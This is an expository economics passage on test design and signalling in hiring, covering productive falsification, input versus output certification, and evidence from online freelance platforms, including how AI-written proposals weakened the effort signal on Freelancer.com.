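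The same approach applies to a hiring test. Suppose applicants' quality, measured from the level at which hiring becomes worthwhile, is spread evenly from −3 to 2. The job is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising a score by x costs γx/(1 + x), where γ measures how hard it is to cheat. If γ is 2, gaining one point costs 1, so with a pass mark of 0 everyone above −1 passes, and those below 0 do so by cheating. The employer gains 0.30 per applicant, compared with 0.40 if he could see true quality.

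The designer can recover the whole 0.40 by raising the pass mark to 1. Only applicants above 0 then find it worthwhile to cheat to reach it, so employers hire exactly the qualified applicants. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this *productive falsification* and prove that the best test must induce it.

If cheating is easier, even the highest pass mark does not deter everyone from cheating. The designer then also passes some people with lower scores at random, so that they gain nothing by cheating.

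| Difficulty of cheating (γ) | Score needed for the best chance of passing | Qualified applicants hired | Applicants just below the standard hired | Employer's gain per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.40 |
| 1.3 | 2 | 100% | 13% | 0.39 |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 13% | 0.31 |
| 0 | none | 0% | 0% | 0 |

In the second row, an applicant just below the standard would pay 0.87 to reach a score of 2, for a net gain of 0.13. The test therefore passes 13% of such applicants when they do not cheat. If cheating is free, every applicant can get any score, so no test is informative.

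The outcome can be accurate for employers even when applicants spend heavily on cheating. When γ is 2, qualified applicants with true quality between 0 and 1 spend an average of 0.61 on cheating, more than half of what the job is worth. Under a simple pass mark of 1, any of them who refused to cheat would be rejected. The model does not include differences in honesty between applicants.

The designer can do better if employers can tell how much cheating goes on. Suppose 30% of applicants are good and worth 1 to the employer, the rest are bad and worth −1, and applicants can cheat without effort or penalty. The test gives good applicants a top grade two-thirds of the time and a middle grade otherwise. It gives bad applicants the middle grade one time in seven and a failing grade otherwise. Without cheating, applicants with the middle grade are worth 0 on average, so an employer is just willing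 to hire them.

Any cheating would bring more bad applicants into the middle grade, and an employer who noticed would stop hiring from it. Losing that chance of a job cancels out the benefit of cheating, so nobody cheats. The employer gains 0.2 per applicant, two-thirds of what he would gain with full information. With only two grades he would gain nothing. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that when there are two levels of quality, the best test always preserves at least half of the full-information gain, but it needs more grades than there are decisions.

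### Rating effort as well as results

A rater who can observe effort may not want to rate results alone. *Inputs or Outputs* (Camboni and Carnehl, 2025) compares tests of inputs, such as hours of training or approved procedures, with tests of outputs, such as the quality of a product. Energy Star tests outputs, since it certifies a product's measured energy use. ISO 9001, a standard for quality management, tests inputs, since it certifies a firm's procedures. LEED certificates for buildings use both kinds of test.

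In this model, a worker of ability θ who puts in effort e produces quality θe, with no element of luck. The same effort costs every worker the same amount. Employers pay only for quality, and the rater wants as much of it as possible. The table shows four pass/fail tests when abilities are spread evenly from 1 to 2 and effort costs e²/2.

| Requirement to pass | Workers who pass | Effort of the least able who passes | Effort of the ablest | Mean quality |
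|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of 3.56 | 67% | 2.67 | 1.78 | 2.37 |
| Effort of 3 | 100%, or nobody | 3 | 3 | 4.5, or 0 |
| Effort of 2 | 100% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Quality of 4.8, or both quality and effort of 2.9 | 100% | 2.9 | 2.4 | 4.2 |

The first row shows the best test of quality alone. Able workers reach the pass mark easily and stop there, so the people whose effort produces the most quality make the least effort. Camboni and Carnehl say that these workers "coast on their talent".

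A test of effort prevents this, but the wage for passing then depends on what employers believe about the people who pass. If everyone makes an effort of 3, average quality is 4.5, which just covers the cost of the effort. If employers suspect that only the least able pass, they pay 3, so nobody makes the effort and nothing contradicts the suspicion. Setting the pass mark at an effort of 2 avoids this risk, because even the least able worker then produces enough to cover the cost of his effort.

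The last row combines both requirements, which Camboni and Carnehl call a *step test*. The minimum quality of 2.9 guarantees that a pass is worth at least that much, which is enough to bring in the ablest workers. Their quality raises the value of a pass, which brings in the others. Camboni and Carnehl prove that a step test is the best pass/fail test for a rater who judges each test by its worst equilibrium. A rater who could count on the best equilibrium would test effort alone.

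The tests that produce higher quality reveal less about each worker's quality. Everyone who passes the quality test has a quality of exactly 3.56 and earns that amount. With the effort mark of 3, everyone earns 4.5, although the least able worker produces quality of 3 and the most able produces 6. With the step test, everyone earns about 4.2, although quality ranges from 2.9 to 4.8. These comparisons assume that workers cannot fake effort. If a firm can document training that never took place, an effort test loses much of its advantage.

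## Evidence from online hiring, 2014 to 2026

Employers on freelance platforms choose strangers based on the information shown on screen, and the platforms keep records of most of it. Economists can therefore see how hiring and pay change when employers have more or less information about a worker.

### Why employers try too few newcomers

An employer can find out how good a newcomer is by hiring him. Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, argues that employers hire too few newcomers because they bear the cost of the information while the worker gets the benefit.

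Suppose half of all newcomers do work worth 1, the other half do work worth 0, and hiring anyone costs 0.6 in pay and supervision. An employer who tries a newcomer loses 0.1 on average on the first job. But half the time he finds a good worker, who would bring a gain of 0.4 on the next job, so the average later gain per newcomer tried is 0.2. The trial is worth making if the employer can keep that gain. But if his review is public, rivals bid up the good worker's pay until the whole 0.4 goes to the worker. The employer is left with the loss, so he does not hire newcomers.

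A newcomer could solve the problem by accepting 0.1 less for his first job. Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu (2025), in *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets*, note that few do. Their survey suggests this is because novice freelancers are unsure of their own ability and think employers take a low wage as a sign of low quality.

In an online marketplace, Pallais hired 952 workers at random and gave some a detailed public evaluation and the others a coarse one. Both being hired and getting the detailed evaluation substantially improved workers' later employment. According to the summary in Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2024), *Do Microcredentials Help New Workers Enter the Market?*, the workers she hired earned considerably more from later projects than a control group without feedback. Because she chose workers at random, those she hired were on average no better than the others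 to begin with.

If employers hired everyone and paid expected quality, a more detailed rating would only move pay from some workers to others. Detail probably helps because employers also decide whether to hire at all. In the example above, suppose that every good worker and four in five bad ones receive praise in a coarse review. A praised worker is then good with probability 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, which does not cover the cost of 0.6, so employers don't hire him. If the review shows exactly how good the work was, employers hire the half who did well.

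### Agencies that vouch for newcomers

Some workers entered oDesk, then the largest online labour market, by joining small "outsourcing agencies", whose names appeared on their members' profiles (Stanton and Thomas 2016, *Landing the first job*). The figures below come from an earlier version of the paper (Stanton and Thomas 2014). Successful freelancers usually founded the agencies and recruited people they already knew offline. Employers still hired and supervised each worker directly, and the agency took about 5% or 6% of the worker's wages.

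In Stanton and Thomas's model, workers stay in the market for two periods, and an agency can tell how good some newcomers are. Suppose 100 newcomers arrive each period, half of them good, and employers have 90 jobs to fill. Good work is again worth 1 and bad work 0. The table shows who gets the jobs once the market has settled.

| | No agency | An agency that can judge 30 newcomers each period |
|---|---|---|
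| Workers the agency vouches for | 0 | 30 |
| Others who have proved themselves on a job | 30 | 20 |
| Untested newcomers | 60 | 40 |
| Total value of the work | 60 | 70 |

The agency vouches only for the 15 good workers among the 30 it can judge, and they keep their jobs for both periods. Employers then need fewer untested newcomers, so less of the work is bad. An untested newcomer earns 0.17 less on his first job than he could elsewhere, in the hope of earning 0.33 more on his second. A worker with an agency earns 0.33 more on both.

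An agency solves the problem Pallais describes because it can recover the cost of judging a worker. It can delete the reviews of anyone who leaves, which gives members a reason to stay. Over 97% of them stayed for their whole career on oDesk. Employers can trust the agency because its score includes the reviews of all current and former members. In Stanton and Thomas's model, employers permanently stop believing an agency once it has vouched for a bad worker. Stanton and Thomas found that agencies were significantly more likely to stop taking on new members after a bad review.

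The data cover about 83,000 new workers outside the United States in 2008 and 2009, of whom 13% belonged to an agency when they first applied for a job. Agency members were at least 75% more likely to find any work than similar workers without an agency, and their first hourly wage was 20% higher. An agency's fee of 5% or 6% therefore took about a third of the extra wage, whereas the monopoly certifier in Lizzeri's model takes all of the gain.

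Agencies may have picked people who would have done well anyway. To check, Stanton and Thomas followed workers who joined an agency after they had started applying for jobs. These workers asked for higher wages as soon as the agency's name appeared on their profiles, and they became more likely to be hired. Their skills are unlikely to have improved so suddenly.

Good reviews raised the hourly wages of experienced agency members by 3%, compared with 10% for other workers. Employers thus seem to have known much more about agency members than about other workers at the start, but not everything. If they could have learned everything from the agency's name, later reviews would not have affected members' pay. Some of both increases may also reflect skills gained on the job.

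Agencies were most common where employers found quality hardest to judge. They accounted for 49% of new workers in technical jobs such as programming, where a client may not know whether the work is good until the project is finished. They accounted for 18% in other jobs, such as data entry.

### Skill certificates

Online tests are a cheaper way to certify the skills of workers whom employers don't know. Kässi and Lehdonvirta studied a large platform that offers over 300 multiple-choice tests on narrow skills, such as a programming language. Workers who pass can show their score and their rank among test-takers on their profiles. The platform does not publish failures, and workers may also hide passes.

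Workers were much more likely to show scores above the median than scores below it. As in Dye's model of missing documents, an employer who sees no certificate cannot tell whether the worker did badly or never took the test, so the market does not unravel into full disclosure.

Kässi and Lehdonvirta used data on 46,791 workers over nine years. They compared each worker's results in the 14 days before and after earning a certificate, assuming that skills barely changed in so short a time. One more certificate raised earnings by 8.9%. The average project was worth 9.7% more, or about $30, but workers won only one extra project for every 63 certificates. A comparison with similar workers who took no test gave almost the same estimates.

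A worker who decided to take freelancing more seriously might have taken a test and applied for better jobs in the same week, which would make certificates look more useful than they are. Kässi and Lehdonvirta report checks that support their estimates, including placebo tests, but they cannot directly test the assumption that workers made no such changes when they earned certificates.

Their model explains who takes the tests. An employer forms a direct impression of the worker, which may be wrong, and also infers his ability from his certificates. The wage is

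λ × (direct impression) + (1 − λ) × (ability inferred from certificates),

where λ is close to 1 if the direct impression is reliable. If λ is 0.8 for one worker and 0.2 for another, the same improvement in inferred ability raises the second worker's wage four times as much. The second worker therefore takes more tests, even if the two are equally able. An employer can infer ability from the number of certificates only if he knows how hard the worker is to judge by other means.

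The evidence fits this account. *Do digital skill certificates help new workers enter the market?*, an earlier version of *Do Microcredentials Help New Workers Enter the Market?* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2022), reports that workers with more certificates were, on average, in a weaker position in the market. Certificates were also worth less to workers with long track records. Lehdonvirta said in an interview about the study that certificates beyond about the eleventh made no difference.

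For workers with no record, the rise in project value was up to 1.5 times the average, but certificates hardly helped them win a first project. Lehdonvirta thinks this is because tests don't measure whether a worker is reliable or communicates well. The earlier version suggests that stricter tests might help newcomers more.

### Measuring the effort in an application

Freelancers also signal ability through their written applications. Galdin and Silbert studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, with budgets of $30 to $250, from January 2021 to July 2024. Each application included a short written proposal and a *bid*, the price the worker wanted for the job. To estimate how employers would choose if they could learn nothing from applications, Galdin and Silbert used only the data from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, about 960,000 applications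 for 33,000 jobs.

Galdin and Silbert measured how well a proposal fitted a job by having a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, mark it 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine questions. Five questions asked whether the worker had engaged with this particular job, for example by showing that he understood its goal. The other four covered general matters such as relevant experience and clear English. Galdin and Silbert counted the first five marks double and rescaled the total to run from 0 to 18. If a proposal was almost identical to another by the same worker, they set the first five marks to zero. A flawless but copied proposal would therefore score 5.1, which was also about the average before language models became common. On a small sample, the model's marks agreed with a human reader's at least as well as two human readers' marks agreed with each other.

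Galdin and Silbert measured effort by the time between a worker's first click on a job and his application. Before ChatGPT's release, this time averaged under a minute and a half. The same worker scored higher when he took longer, so the score partly reflects effort and not just a talent for writing.

### Before and after language models

In April 2023, Freelancer.com added a button that writes a proposal from the job description and the worker's profile. Employers cannot see who has used it. Its proposals scored 11.9 on average, higher than most workers had ever scored on their own.

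| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that would improve a worker's chances as much as a typical (one standard deviation) rise in score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star finish for each extra point of score | 1.7 percentage points | none |
| Change in score when a worker doubles the time he spends | +0.43 | +0.35 without the button, −0.24 with it |

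Before ChatGPT, when the average bid was $149, employers were willing to pay about $9 more for each extra point of score. By 2024, they were willing to pay only about $3 more. The estimates control for the worker's bid, reputation on the platform, country and how soon they found the job, and include only applications that the employer probably looked at.

Proposal scores were more spread out in 2024 than before, but employers could no longer learn much about a worker from them. Among hired workers, those with higher scores had been more likely to finish the job with five stars. By 2024 the estimated link was zero, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a link as strong as the earlier one. Time spent on the application still predicted a five-star finish almost as well as before, but employers could not see that time, and the score had become a much poorer guide to it.

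The average job also drew more applications after ChatGPT's release, 63 compared with 29 before, and a larger share came from workers who had never been hired on the platform. But the same workers' average score rose sharply when the button appeared, which suggests that the software, rather than a change in who was applying, raised scores.

### The estimated model

To work out what the signal had been worth, Galdin and Silbert combined Spence's model with an auction. A worker knows his ability and the lowest price at which he would do the job, k. He chooses a bid b and an effort e, and his expected payoff is

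P(b, e) × (b − k) − e²/(2θ),

where P is his chance of being hired. The last term is the cost of effort, which he bears whether or not he gets the job, and it is lower for abler workers. Effort raises his score on average, but chance also affects the score. The employer sees the bid, the proposal and the worker's profile, uses Bayes' rule to estimate his ability, and picks the applicant who offers the best combination of ability and price, or hires nobody.

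Galdin and Silbert can estimate P from the platform's records, but not k or θ. They infer those by assuming that each worker made the choice that was best for him. Suppose a worker bids $140 and has a 4% chance of being hired, which would fall by 0.05 percentage points if he asked for another dollar. On average, he would gain 4 cents from the higher bid and lose 0.0005 × (140 − k) dollars from the lower chance of being hired. If $140 is his best bid, the gain and the loss must be equal, so his profit if hired is $80 and k is $60.

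Suppose another minute of effort would raise his chance by half a percentage point, which is worth 0.005 × $80, or 40 cents. If he stopped after 1.5 minutes, his marginal cost at that point must have been 40 cents a minute. The marginal cost is e/θ, where e is minutes of effort and θ is ability, so θ is 1.5/0.4, or 3.75. A worker in the same position who spent three minutes would have a θ of 7.5. In the model, extra effort for the same reward is evidence of ability.

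Employers in the model would pay about $52 more for a worker whose ability is one standard deviation higher on a logarithmic scale. They value a worker at the 80th percentile of ability $97 more than one at the 20th. Workers' reputation, country and time of arrival explain only about 3% of the differences in ability, so employers relied mainly on proposals.

Even before language models, the signal's correlation with ability was only 0.55, so a straight-line prediction from scores explained about 30% of the variance in ability. Under the rule that ties wages to the variance a rating explains, employers would on average value a worker only about $3 more for each extra $10 his ability was worth.

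### The market without the signal

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market with proposals that take no effort to write and reveal nothing about ability. Workers compete on price alone, and employers estimate ability from workers' profiles. The table shows how workers' chances of being hired change.

| | Those willing to work for least (lowest fifth of k) | Those who need the highest price (highest fifth of k) | Everyone in the ability group |
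|---|---|---|---|
| Ablest fifth | −14.9% | −24.1% | −19% |
| Least able fifth | +13.8% | +38.6% | +14% |

Able workers lose most when they need a high price, because the signal had been their only way to justify it. Those willing to work for little can still compete on price, but they lose the advantage their proposals gave them. Less able workers with a high k gain the most in percentage terms, though few employers hire them in either case.

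More able workers also tend to need higher pay. The correlation is only 0.19, but it means that price competition favours less able workers. Galdin and Silbert point out that if more able workers had been cheaper, hiring by price would have undone much of the damage.

The total losses are small. The average winning bid falls by 5%, from $108 to $103, and the share of jobs that lead to a hire falls by 0.6 percentage points. Workers as a group lose 4% of their surplus, even though they save the effort of writing. Employers gain slightly, by less than 1%, because lower prices outweigh the drop in worker ability. The combined surplus of workers and employers falls by 1%.

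This simulation isolates one effect of language models and does not predict the 2024 market. It leaves out the rise in applications and any help language models give with the coding itself. It also assumes that employers learn nothing from proposals, whereas in 2024 they still paid a little more for high-scoring ones.

### Objections to the signalling account

Employers may have liked tailored proposals for reasons other than the effort behind them. Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton found that software help with résumé writing led to more hires, and Galdin and Silbert acknowledge that such evidence contradicts the signalling account. If better writing were only a signal of ability, helping everyone write better should make it less useful to employers. Galdin and Silbert reply that before ChatGPT, employers paid more for proposals that engaged with the job, but there was no clear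 sign that they paid more for general polish. A tidy résumé may make a worker's real skills easier to see.

Another objection is that Galdin and Silbert assume, in estimating the model, that employers learn nothing about ability from a worker's bid. The novices surveyed by Ahmed and colleagues believe that employers do judge ability by price. If they are right, a high bid would signal ability, and able workers might lose less than the simulation suggests when proposals stop signaling it.

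Galdin and Silbert also estimate that over a quarter of workers would pay to be hired. They attribute this to the value of a first review, which the model leaves out. Newcomers who want that review might work harder on their applications, so some of what the model measures as ability could be eagerness.

### Testing the conditions for revelation

In Spence's account, a signal must take time, effort or money to produce, and it must take less of these for abler workers. Language models tested the first condition by making tailored proposals almost effortless to write. High scores then stopped predicting good work, and employers paid less for them.

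Galdin and Silbert assume the second condition, that better workers find it easier to write a good application, and use it to calculate ability, so their estimates cannot confirm it. Workers who spent longer on applications did better on the job, which is some support from outside the model, but they may have spent longer because that particular job suited them. A direct test would measure ability separately, for example by giving randomly chosen workers a paid trial as Pallais did, and then check whether the better workers found it easier to write a good application.

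These studies also cannot show whether each worker's average wage equals his quality, because that would require a reliable measure of quality, and inflated star ratings are a poor one. In addition, the theory has employers bidding for workers, whereas on these platforms workers bid for jobs and keep a margin. Better information can therefore affect who is hired more than it affects pay. In the simulation without proposals, the most able workers' chances of being hired fell much more than average pay did. Skill certificates, by contrast, got workers better-paid projects but hardly any more of them.

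Kässi and Lehdonvirta assume a separating equilibrium. Their results match its predictions, for example that certificates matter most to workers whom employers find hard to judge. However, employers could also value certificates more for such workers if able and less able workers often earned the same ones. Researchers would have to compare the later work of people with identical certificates to tell the two cases apart.
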